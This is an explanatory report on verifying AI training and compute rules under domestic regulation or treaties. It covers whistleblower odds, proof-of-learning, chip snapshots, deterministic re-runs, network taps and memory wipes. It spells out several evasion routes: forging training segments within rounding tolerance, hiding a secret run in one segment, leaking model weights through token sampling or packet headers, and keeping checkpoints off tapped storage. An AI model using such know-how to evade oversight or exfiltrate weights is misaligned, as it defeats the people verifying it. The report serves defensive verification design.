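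How well they would work is unknown. If n people know about a violation and each independently has a probability q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If 287 people knew of a violation and each independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 76 per cent. With ten people, it would be about 5 per cent. Nobody has measured how likely AI developers are to report a violation, and people who share an employer and a fear of punishment do not decide independently. A state could also confine the secret to a few carefully chosen people and watch them closely.

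Recent events at OpenAI suggest that q could easily fall. The company dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear makes reports less likely, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

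There may be fewer potential witnesses as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Anyone who removed that behaviour would become another potential witness.

### Whether rival states need to accept it

A government that distrusts its rival has little reason to accept evidence the rival could have arranged. Baker and colleagues assume that a state could get its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and AI developers to support the same false account. Cloud bills and audits by domestic firms would then lose their value as evidence, because the firms that produce them could be part of the deception. Whistleblowers would have to defy their government as well as their employer, possibly from a country they cannot leave.

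A national regulator is in a much stronger position. A company cannot normally order its bank, its cloud provider and its chip supplier to lie. The state can question employees under penalty of law, compel each of these firms to hand over records, and prosecute. The regulator may also be able to trust the counters built into the chips, in which case, Baker and colleagues note, it does not need external sensors to estimate computation. For domestic rules, then, a mixture of reports, records from outside companies and protected witnesses may be enough to deter a company that fears being caught.

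This reply is weaker for the largest developers. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud, so fewer of the records come from other companies. The reply also depends on a regulator asking for the compute figure and comparing it with outside records. The European Commission has the power to do this, but the American state laws do not require it.

Some of these methods could still help verify a treaty if the inspected state agreed to them. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews. Visiting inspectors could also meet employees in person. But a rival state would still want evidence that doesn't depend on the other side's employees being brave enough to speak up.

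## The case for recording training and re-running random parts

Training is a computation, so anyone with the same starting weights, data, settings and code can repeat it and check whether it produces the same model. This check doesn't rely on whistleblowers or honest banks. Repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original, but checkpoints divide the run into segments. The verifier can load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next and compare the result with the checkpoint the developer saved. If the developer can't predict which segments the verifier will choose, any segment it falsifies could be caught.

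### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a procedure, though for other uses. The owner of a stolen model could use it to show who had trained the model. Someone who paid strangers to train a model on their own computers could use it to check the work.

The prover saves the weights every k steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. It encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The prover can keep the data until the verifier asks for particular batches. Because the hashes are already fixed, the prover cannot invent suitable data afterwards.

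The verifier first checks the starting weights. Developers normally draw these at random, so a statistical test can check whether the first checkpoint looks random. If training started from an existing model, the prover must supply a proof for that model too, and so on back to a random start. Without this rule, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start.

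Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the segments with the largest moves. It accepts a segment if its own result lies within a distance δ of the reported checkpoint. Repeating only these segments saves work and targets those most likely to be forged. Honest training moves the weights in small steps, while a forger who connects a random start to somebody else's finished model without doing the training has to make a large jump somewhere. Jia and colleagues want checking to cost less than training, and forging to cost at least as much. They argue that working backwards from a finished model to a believable history takes at least as much computation as training forwards.

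That is too weak for a treaty. Shavit points out that a developer hiding a violation can edit the model's true training history, which the thief in an ownership dispute has never seen. A government might also be willing to pay twice the price of a run to keep it secret. He therefore asks for proof that the reported transcript is the original or very close to it, but leaves finding a secure and efficient protocol for this as an open problem.

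### Tying the transcript to the chips

Re-execution alone shows only that a transcript is internally consistent. A prover could hand over a flawless record of training a harmless model while its chips were training a different one. Shavit closes this gap by having the chips themselves keep records.

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so each chip holds part of the weights, called a shard. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip at random moments, copies the shard to the owner's storage and computes a hash of it. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the verifier trusts. The pauses have to be random, or the prover could swap in harmless weights just before each one. They also have to be rare, because the other chips in a training run may have to wait during each pause. Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every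 ten days on average. The firmware is the weak point because a hostile state might alter it, and other researchers prefer to capture evidence outside the chip.

The developer stores a training transcript for every run and reports the hash of the matching transcript for each snapshot. Small runs need transcripts too, because a shard alone does not reveal the size of the run it came from. When a failure sends a run back to an earlier checkpoint, the transcript also has to keep the abandoned steps. Otherwise, even an honest developer could have a snapshot that matches nothing in its records.

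Inspectors then choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of physical tampering. They can visit the data centre, or the owner can remove sensitive parts such as the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site. The prover loads the transcript's data, settings and checkpoints into a trusted cluster with no outside connection. Programs there confirm that everything matches the earlier hashes, repeat some segments of the training and test whether the run obeyed the rule, so the verifier learns the result without seeing the raw data. A shard contains millions of numbers or more, so an unrelated run would have practically no chance of producing the same ones.

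All this covers only chips the verifier knows about. Shavit therefore wants an international directory of chip owners that tracks chips from the factory onward. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, which efficient training needs. Whoever holds a wafer or chip would be responsible for its loss until the next holder took over. The random inspections would also confirm that the registered owner still has the chip.

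The number of inspections follows from a short calculation. Suppose a share r of the prover's chips works on a forbidden run, and each of those chips has a probability q of holding an incriminating snapshot when an inspector looks at it. Then n random inspections find at least one such chip with probability

1 − (1 − r × q)ⁿ

If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that has worked on the run for 30 days has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one. Shavit used Nvidia's H100, assumed that the prover spreads the run over a year, and aimed for a 90 per cent chance of detection.

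| Size of the forbidden run (FLOP) | H100 chips needed for a year | Inspections a year if the prover owns 100,000 chips | If it owns 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are easy to find because they occupy many chips. One estimate is that finding runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming there are ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

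He makes the task look harder than it is by assuming that the prover uses every chip at its peak speed. Beam's pre-training reached a utilisation of 18 per cent. An equally inefficient forbidden run would need more than five times as many chips, so catching it would take less than a fifth as many inspections. Other factors make the task harder. The figures hold for runs of at least twice the permitted size, because snapshots taken before a run passes the limit show only legal training. A run slightly over the limit leaves few incriminating snapshots, unless the verifier sets its own threshold lower. The work also grows with the number of chips in the world and with their speed, because faster chips let the prover finish a given run on fewer of them.

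Shavit calls the design a set of open problems and acknowledges several gaps. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Several companies under one government could each lend a few chips to a shared run, so the verifier has to treat the world's chips as a single stock. The most serious gap is that firmware cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Until it can, some chips must be exempt from taking snapshots. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the prover agrees to have monitored, and a state that wanted to hide a training run would use the exempt ones.

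### How many segments to repeat

Random checks on a transcript follow the same arithmetic as random checks on chips. Let f be the share of segments that are false. One segment drawn at random is honest with probability 1 − f, and m segments drawn independently are all honest with probability (1 − f)ᵐ. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If 1 per cent of the segments are false, 300 random samples give the verifier a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If 0.1 per cent are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 samples for the same chance. When the fraction of false segments, f, is small, the number of samples needed is about 3 ÷ f.

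The length of the run appears nowhere in the formula. At the same scale and with segments of the same length, a run of 180 days needs no more samples than a run of 90 days. What drives the cost is the size of the smallest violation that the verifier wants to catch. The dense example model, which cost about $500 million to train over 90 days, shows how steeply it rises. A 24-minute segment of that run costs about $93,000 to repeat. Catching a transcript that is 10 per cent false takes 29 segments, or $2.7 million. At 1 per cent false, the bill is $28 million. At 0.1 per cent, 3,000 samples are more than half of all the segments in the run and cost $278 million. (When the sample is this large, the verifier can avoid drawing the same segment twice and needs somewhat fewer.)

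Re-execution can catch a large false claim with few samples. If a developer describes half of a run falsely, five samples expose it 97 per cent of the time. Checking a rule about 90 per cent of the training data, as Baker and colleagues aim to do, also looks practical on these figures. But a rule that forbids a fixed amount of something gets harder to check as runs grow. A secret addition of 10²⁴ FLOP is 0.56 per cent of the example run and takes about 540 samples to catch. In a run ten times as large, the same addition is a tenth of that share and takes about ten times as many samples.

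Random sampling is a poor defence against two kinds of violation. The first is a very small change to the data. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B* that a few examples are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. Their model took 80,957 training steps. If one were false, checking 3,000 steps at random would find it less than 4 per cent of the time.

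A prover can also confine a large falsification to a single segment. It could report honest training on harmless data up to some point, jump to the weights of a secretly trained model, and report honest training again from there. Random checks on 300 of the 5,400 segments in the example run would probably miss the jump. Jia and colleagues' rule of re-running the segments where the weights change most would probably find it, since the weights of two separately trained models are usually far apart. A verifier therefore has reason to divide its checks between random segments and suspicious ones.

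### Why honest repeats differ

The argument so far depends on an honest segment giving the same result when repeated. In ordinary practice the result differs slightly, because computers round after each operation and the order of additions can therefore change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.004 at each step, rounds back to 1.00, and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

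AI chips add long lists of numbers by splitting them among thousands of parallel threads. Different chip models split the lists differently, and on some operations even a single chip adds the parts in whatever order the threads finish. The order also depends on the number of chips in a run and how the model is split among them. Donaghy and colleagues list other reasons results differ between machines. Some hardware multiplies and adds in one operation and rounds once, while other hardware uses two operations and rounds twice. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's by default do not. Random number generators also differ, so the same seed produces different draws on different machines.

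Software can remove most of this variation if the machine stays the same. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, has a deterministic mode, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the mode's guarantee covers only one release on one platform.

The trend towards coarser number formats makes this problem worse. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared the predictions of a model with 8 billion parameters when it was spread over two chips and over four. The switch changed 18 times as many predicted tokens in a 4-bit format as in a 16-bit format. They also trained the model in the 4-bit format on AMD and Nvidia chips, using each manufacturer's usual software. The training loss (the measure of prediction error) differed between the two from the first step onwards. On web text the typical gap was 0.75 per cent, and the largest was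 13 per cent.

The verifier needs a tolerance δ because honest re-runs can differ slightly, but a dishonest prover can exploit it. Jia and colleagues suggest, as one option, setting δ to the average size of a few weight updates. A prover could then replace one batch in every segment with forbidden data. Each replacement would move the weights by about one update, which might stay within the limit. A tighter limit would reject honest developers only because their chips round differently.

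Shavit reports that researchers have since forged some early proofs of learning, and he and others have proposed several defences. One is to make the prover commit to its data order and settings before training starts, when it can't tailor them to fit because it doesn't yet know what weights the run will produce or when a chip will record them. Another is to require that the starting weights come from a known random generator with a short seed. The verifier can then recompute them exactly, so the prover can't pass off a trained model as a random start or report one long run as many short ones. Shavit also suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that the prover has to submit its transcript without knowing every test it will face.

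*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines such defences, starting with those that need the least compute. These first tests check every segment for odd jumps in the loss or weights, or for signs that the model did not see the declared data, and the verifier re-runs only a few segments. The paper claims that the combination handles all the attacks published by then. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh object that it works only for supervised learning, in which the correct answers come with the data, and that it assumes models briefly fit recent examples too closely, which may not always be true.

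These measures make forgery harder but don't prove it impossible. A cleaner solution is to make honest repeats identical to the last bit, so that the tolerance can be zero.

### Exact repeats

Srivastava and colleagues did this on a small scale. In their method, the trainer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's result to 32 bits. Differences between chips first appear in the last digits, so the rounding usually removes them. Occasionally the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so one party rounds up, the other rounds down, and the runs diverge. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice in close cases.

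They tested the method on three older Nvidia chips (the A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti) with two models. One was ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and the other was GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, which they trained further on Shakespeare. The results matched exactly for every pair of chips. The trainer's work took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the log took up about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights. The auditor needed only about 20 of the logged choices per step.

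The log creates a small loophole. A trainer that knows which chip the auditor will use could try different rounding choices and keep the model it likes best. But all these models come from the declared data and settings, and Srivastava and colleagues found that rounding differences change a model much less than shuffling the data does. They also describe a way to settle disputes. Both parties store hashes of their checkpoints in a tree, so that a single hash identifies the whole sequence. If the final hashes differ, the parties repeatedly halve the disputed stretch until they find the first step on which they disagree, and a judge repeats only that step. For a run of 80,957 steps, this search takes about 17 rounds.

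The experiments did not include large training runs. GPT-2 has about 1/600 as many parameters as the Swiss model Apertus, each run used a single chip, and the paper leaves training across many chips to future work. Modern AI chips get their speed from calculating in 16 bits or fewer, so using 64-bit numbers would also waste much of that speed.

In 2026, Donaghy and colleagues released OPEN-1B, a model that extended exactly repeatable training to a cluster. It comes from Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on networks of untrusted computers. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 chips for about 28 days. Anyone can repeat any step of its pre-training on Nvidia chips, Apple chips or ordinary processors and get the same bits.

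The team achieved this by removing the causes of variation. Their software adds every list of numbers in a fixed order, never merges a multiplication with an addition, and treats the tiniest numbers as zero on all hardware. It calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how work is divided among chips. The order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of chips either. An auditor with one machine can do the work of all 48 chips in turn and add up their gradients in the order the cluster used. The developers published a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step, and they hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps and together cover them all. That would catch a single false step that random sampling misses, but only because everything, including the data, is public.

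The exact software ran 5.2 times slower than ordinary PyTorch on the full cluster and 6.8 times slower on a single group of eight chips. Utilisation was about 5 per cent. Computing the hashes at every step added six seconds per step and cut the remaining speed by 22 per cent, though the team expects to eliminate nearly all of that by moving the work onto the chips. A 5.2-fold slowdown would add more than $2 billion to the cost of the $500 million example run, whereas repeating even 1,000 segments of 24 minutes would cost less than $100 million. Shavit thinks a 1 per cent overhead would be much easier to accept than a 20 per cent one, and the overhead here is more than 400 per cent.

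Rhyner and colleagues found a method for 4-bit training that takes much less compute. Their method, CertiSum, makes the order of addition irrelevant instead of fixing it. Four-bit numbers have so little precision that each product is a whole-number multiple of a common unit. The chip adds these products in a 32-bit register, which holds whole numbers exactly up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. If the absolute values of the products, measured in that unit, add up to less than this limit, no rounding happens and any order gives the same total. In one 200-step test, 99.2 per cent of matrix multiplication results met this condition. The software checks a quick upper bound on this sum for each result and recalculates the result exactly if the bound is too high. For some operations, including attention, it uses exact arithmetic from the start.

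Training an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps with this method produced identical weights on AMD and Nvidia chips. The weights also stayed identical when the number and arrangement of the chips changed four times during a run. At the larger input sizes, each step took 12 to 60 per cent longer than in ordinary 4-bit training, but no longer than in 16-bit training. The cross-vendor test covered fewer than a million tokens on at most four chips at a time, so it shows that the arithmetic works but provides little evidence about training for weeks on thousands of chips.

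### What developers of large models already do

Exact re-runs are hardest to achieve across different makes of chip, but they are common on the same machines because developers want them for their own debugging. When a run goes wrong, engineers need to repeat the faulty step, and they cannot tell a programming error from rounding noise if every repeat differs. Google's *Scaling Up Models and Data with t5x and seqio* (2022) describes a fixed data order that lets training restart from any point. Google's engineers used it to skip batches that made training unstable.

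The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained on tens of thousands of chips within 30 days. Its developers made every computing and communication operation deterministic and obtained identical loss values whenever they repeated a step. The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) reports the same practice for a later model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek uses deterministic software for pre-training, later training and inference, with "minimal performance overhead". The company says it does this to debug, analyse stability and keep the later stages of training consistent.

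Estimates of the overhead of deterministic training vary widely. *DASH* (2026) calls the practice increasingly standard in industry, but says it can cut throughput by up to 37.9 per cent. The paper also presents a schedule that runs the most affected part of the work up to 1.28 times as fast as the usual deterministic version. Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2 per cent for Megatron Core, Nvidia's library for large training runs, as long as the arrangement of the chips does not change.

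The cheapest option for a verifier is therefore to use the same chip model, software and arrangement as the prover. The verifier can use separate chips of that model, since *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) found that chips of the same model produce bit-identical results on deterministic work even when their speeds differ. The transcript must then record the exact version of every program, along with the data and settings.

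The arrangement of chips is harder to reproduce. A trusted cluster will be far smaller than the prover's, and fewer chips normally add numbers in a different order. The smaller cluster could imitate the larger one by having each chip do the work of many in turn, as OPEN-1B's auditors do. With a hundredth of the chips, a six-second step would then take at least ten minutes. That is tolerable for a sample of single steps, but the verifier needs the exact state of the training program at the start of each one, and storing a full checkpoint at every step is infeasible. The prover could instead publish a hash of the state at every step. When the verifier picked a step, the prover would rebuild the state from the nearest earlier checkpoint, and the verifier would check it against the hash. This way, most of the repeated work could run on the prover's own chips without anyone having to trust them.

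Under a treaty, a state may not want to rely on processors that its rival designed. If it uses others, re-runs must match exactly across different manufacturers' chips, which CertiSum has shown only in short tests. Hardware faults can cause mismatches even between identical chips. LongCat-Flash's developers built in checks for silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without warning. If a few such errors go undetected, an honest transcript will contain segments that no one can reproduce. The verifier would have to tolerate a small number of mismatches, and a prover could try to hide false segments among them.

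Reinforcement learning needs separate treatment because developers usually generate attempts with one program and update the weights with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) proposes removing this difference by making both programs add numbers in the same order. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first widely noted software for exactly repeatable inference reduced throughput by about 61.5 per cent, and a later version by about 34 per cent. It also reports that engineers have extended the approach to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

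Even with exact arithmetic, a developer cannot commit to this data in advance, because the model writes it during training. Shavit leaves this case open. The prover could commit to each batch of attempts as it appears and store the text, which takes little space. The verifier could then check separately that the model at that moment would have written those attempts and that the scores and the update followed from them. If an attempt involved searching the web or running a program, the verifier would also need a record of the results, and would have to trust that record or check it another way.

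OPEN-1B's pre-training, which outsiders can repeat in full detail, took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Beam's. The much larger LongCat-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 runs also used deterministic software, but the evidence that they can be repeated exactly comes from their developers' own reports. In a convincing test at frontier scale, an outside party would choose segments after the developer had committed to its transcript, then repeat them on chips the developer did not control. This test needs no new hardware if the developer already trains deterministically, but Shavit's link between transcript and chip would still need firmware that both sides trust.

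## The case for capturing evidence on the network

Shavit's snapshots depend on firmware inside each AI chip, and a state has little reason to trust the firmware on a rival's chips. Some researchers therefore want to collect the evidence from the cables that carry data to and from the chips, using network taps, which are devices that copy or fingerprint the data passing through a cable. Technicians could add taps to existing data centres, and the taps could be simple enough for both sides to examine.

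*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya (2026), makes the case for capturing evidence on the network. It is extremely hard to prove that a modern processor has no hidden flaw. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing trace impurities in the silicon, without adding or moving any circuit. These changes are hard to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic instruments that rival states could both trust, and they succeeded only with very simple chips. New AI chips with trustworthy monitors would also take years to arrive, while Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy in weeks or months.

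He also argues that totals reveal too little. The number of FLOP in a training run does not show whether a developer tested the model before releasing it or whether customers use it for something forbidden. He wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, so that inspectors could later check compliance with almost any rule.

Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people at a verification workshop in Berkeley largely agreed on a similar plan. It combines add-on devices outside the chips with a separate cluster that checks the evidence and releases very little information. Finance already uses similar equipment. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic, because European rules require such records. But an exchange controls its own monitoring equipment, while under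 a treaty the equipment would be in a building owned by the party suspected of cheating.

### From a customer's question to a finding

Suppose an AI company serves a chatbot from a pod, a group of a few hundred chips connected to the outside only through tapped cables. A customer's question arrives, the chips generate an answer, and the answer leaves by the same cable. The tap copies all traffic in both directions, including file transfers and engineers' commands. It divides this stream into groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and computes a hash of each group. It doesn't need to detect where one message ends and the next begins.

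The verifier receives only the hashes. Each hash is a commitment, which fixes a record without revealing it. If the prover later changes the question or the answer, the hash will no longer match. Both sides independently record when each hash arrives, because the last digits of a timestamp from the tap could carry a hidden message.

The prover keeps the plaintext (the original data), or enough information to reproduce it exactly. It also writes a manifest that lists what each stretch of hashes represents, such as an answer to a customer or a file download. The manifest is only the prover's claim, but it helps the verifier choose which kinds of work to examine.

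Later, the verifier challenges a random selection of hashes by sending them to an evaluation site, a small, guarded set of computers inside the prover's data centre that connects to the outside only through a few controlled cables. The prover has to give the site the matching plaintext, along with the model's exact weights, the type of chip, the software versions, the batch size and the way the chips divided the work. The computers hash the plaintext to confirm that it matches the commitment and reassemble the packets into a question and an answer. They then run the declared model on the question, using the recorded settings to reproduce the rounding errors, and check that it gives the committed answer.

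Once the computers have established what the chips did, they check whether the rules allowed it. Comparing the model with a list of approved models is easy. Deciding whether an answer helped someone with a forbidden task takes judgement, and Cankaya suggests using AI models as automated inspectors. Only a finding in an agreed format leaves the site. If everything is in order, the finding could repeat the challenged hashes; otherwise it could point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

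If the prover cannot produce data that matches a challenged hash, it fails the check. If the data match but the model gives a different answer, the cause could be a lie or a technical fault, and the two sides have to investigate. As long as the prover keeps the plaintext, the verifier can also recheck old records with newer software, so a cheating prover would have to evade detection methods that don't exist yet.

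### How each side checks the other's electronics

In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only processors made in its own country. The evaluation site therefore has at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All of them receive the same data, and no finding leaves the site unless their results match. An attacker would have to corrupt every set in the same way, so the sets should have as few parts and as little code in common as possible.

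The verifier's machines handle the prover's secrets, so the prover needs to know everything they send out. It can use an optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that light from one also enters the other. A splitter on the tap's outgoing cable gives the prover the same stream of hashes that the verifier receives. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares the two streams. If a corrupted tap sent part of the model's weights in place of a hash, the streams would differ.

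The tap could still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light pulses. To prevent this, the prover converts the signal to electricity and sends it on with its own laser, on its own schedule. This gives the prover a chance to alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's tap, which compares it with the original. Challenges enter the evaluation site through a cable with only a laser at the sending end and only a light sensor at the receiving end, so the site has no equipment for sending data back through it.

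Both sides therefore have to trust the splitters, the one-way cables and the enclosures around the machines, but they don't have to trust any of the digital parts. The parts they do have to trust contain no processor and run no software. Inspectors can pull one out without warning and study it under a microscope.

Repeating the work of a large model takes AI chips that are too complex for anyone to vet fully. Cankaya proposes pairing each chip with a small, simple computer that its owner can secure. The small computer passes the inputs to the chip but withholds the answer the prover committed to. A corrupted chip cannot fake a match with an answer it has never received, so it has to do the calculation.

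A malicious device can still leak one bit of information by causing a disagreement, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. Cankaya also leaves open how to install and power the machines securely. His design relies on trust in the people who lay and watch over the cables rather than trust in chips. That trust may be easier to establish, but it is still a lot to ask of rival states.

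### What a tap at the edge captures

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a tap for all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The tap sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, it has to store the keys with its records so that the evaluation site can decrypt the records later.

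The device hashes the content of each packet but not the header, which holds addresses and other delivery details. A prover could hide messages in the header's free fields. For example, a data centre opening a connection can choose among 28,232 port numbers, and each choice can carry almost 15 bits. The device therefore overwrites such fields with random numbers, which the prover and the verifier produce together. Each commits to a value before either reveals theirs, and they then combine the two values, so neither can control the result. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the messages a prover could hide in their timing.

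Cankaya and colleagues estimate the volume of data for a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips, assuming each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second for customers. Chatbot services often send each token in its own wrapper of about 200 bytes, so the data centre would send 40 gigabytes a second. The prover would have to store about 1,260 PB a year, on drives costing about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices. If the device hashed every token's packet separately, the verifier would have another 200 PB of hashes to store.

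These figures are deliberately pessimistic. If the prover stored four bytes per token and rebuilt the wrappers when needed, a year of output would take 25 PB and cost about $500,000 at $20 per TB. Hashing each packet separately would be unsafe because a model has only about 200,000 possible tokens. A verifier could hash a packet for each one in advance and look up what the model had written. Hashing packets in groups of 100 would prevent this and reduce the verifier's records to about 2 PB.

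An edge tap makes it harder to get the results of a secret computation out of the building, though it does not stop the computation itself. The largest remaining channel for smuggling data out is the model's own output. Language models choose partly at random among likely next tokens, and a prover could encode a message in those choices. If the verifier tolerates small rounding differences when it repeats the work, the prover can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At full output, 200,000 chips could then leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. Requiring every answer to repeat exactly would almost close this channel. The prover could still send data by faking hardware failures, but only about 1,000 bits a day.

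In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya gives a far lower rough estimate of 100 bits a second for an edge tap whose hidden channels are constrained. He thinks the most important unknown in judging whether edge taps are enough on their own is whether that figure holds on real traffic. The tap also doesn't limit hidden messages going in, so a prover could still send instructions for a secret run.

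### What happens inside the building

Most of a data centre's traffic never reaches the edge. Cankaya compares the places where a verifier could tap it, with costs as a share of the whole data centre's cost:

| Place | What the tap would capture | Estimated cost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | Questions, answers, file transfers, commands | Under 0.01% | Messages hidden in ordinary output |
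| Storage network | Data and weights that chips load, checkpoints they save | 0.3–0.5% | Splitters may weaken the light too much |
| Fibre links between chips | Random samples of gradients and other intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% | Very high speeds and many links |
| Copper links inside racks | Intermediate results that stay in a rack | No estimate | Manufacturers would have to help |

Copper is the most serious problem. Optical fiber can be tapped with a splitter that divides the light, but a tap on a copper cable has to read the electrical signal, clean it up and send it on. Cankaya expects copper taps to be expensive and to take at least a year to get ready for production. Manufacturers are also using copper to connect larger groups of chips. Nvidia's current racks link 72 chips this way, and Cankaya expects groups of 576.

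Some of Google's pods contain more than 9,000 chips. If the network linking the chips were tapped only between such pods, an entire frontier training run could take place without its traffic crossing a tap. Beam's pre-training used few enough chips to fit inside such a pod.

Taps on the storage network could still catch such a run, because training has to load its data and save checkpoints. A cheat who saved no checkpoints would probably lose the run to a hardware failure. But a cheat could keep checkpoints off the storage network by saving them to the servers' own disks.

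### Cost, speed and what exists so far

Cankaya wants verification to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. These limits are guesses about what governments and companies would accept. In theory, edge taps fall well below both. He estimates that 256 chips serving customers send out about 0.77 gigabits a second, so a data centre with 200,000 chips would send about 600. Even if the real traffic were 100 times as heavy, about 150 reprogrammable chips and 300 optical transceivers could hash it all. The materials would cost $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

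Storing the plaintext could cost far more than the taps. At the pessimistic 200 bytes per token, a data centre of that size would fill about 2.5 million TB of drives a year, costing $50 million, or 0.5 per cent of the price of Colossus 1. If the traffic were 100 times as heavy and the prover had to keep it all, the drives would cost $5 billion a year and exceed everything Seagate ships in a quarter. The prover could greatly reduce this cost by storing repeated files only once, or by keeping records for a month instead of a year. But Cankaya lists the actual make-up of data centre traffic as an open question, so it is uncertain whether the whole system would meet the 1 per cent target. Guards and evaluation sites would add to the cost.

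The hardware is less advanced than the cost estimates. Cankaya and colleagues tested their edge device only as a Python simulation, which processed about 39 megabits a second. The data centre in their storage estimate sends about 8,000 times as much. Dedicated hardware should be much faster, and researchers at Rice University have reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from headers and timing at 100 gigabits a second. But they assumed that everyone trusts the switch's owner. According to Cankaya, nobody has built the same function into the simpler, fixed circuits that a treaty would probably require.

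Amodo Design, an engineering company, has compared tap technologies and is studying whether splitters leave enough light for the fastest links. The answer will largely determine whether taps inside data centres can be ready quickly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration of the edge device in a few months, using one server for the prover and one for the verifier. It therefore seems plausible that edge taps could be installed within weeks or months of a treaty, but only if someone has already finished a working version and tried to defeat it.

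### Guards and memory wipes

Taps miss anything the prover sends to or from its machines by another route. An employee could carry out a disk, or a hidden transmitter could use radio or the power lines. Cankaya therefore relies on guards, cameras, sensors, power-line filters and radio jamming. He aims to keep hidden channels below a few thousand bits a second, not to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits a second, smuggling out a 1 TB model would take about 250 years. The evaluation site needs stricter protection because the verifier's own machines handle the prover's secrets there, and leaking even a few bits could matter.

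Memory wiping further supports this approach. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the replies. A machine that had kept a secret model would not have room for all the random data, so it would have to fetch some pieces from elsewhere and would reply too slowly. A wipe can therefore destroy a secret model or an unfinished training run.

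Amodo tried memory wipes on Nvidia's H200 chips. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* estimates that a full wipe of a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mostly because disks are slow to write to, and about 43 minutes without the disks. A weekly wipe would take up 14 per cent of the machine's time with the disks and 0.4 per cent without them. Skipping the disks makes frequent wipes practical but leaves a place to hide checkpoints.

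### Why inference may come first

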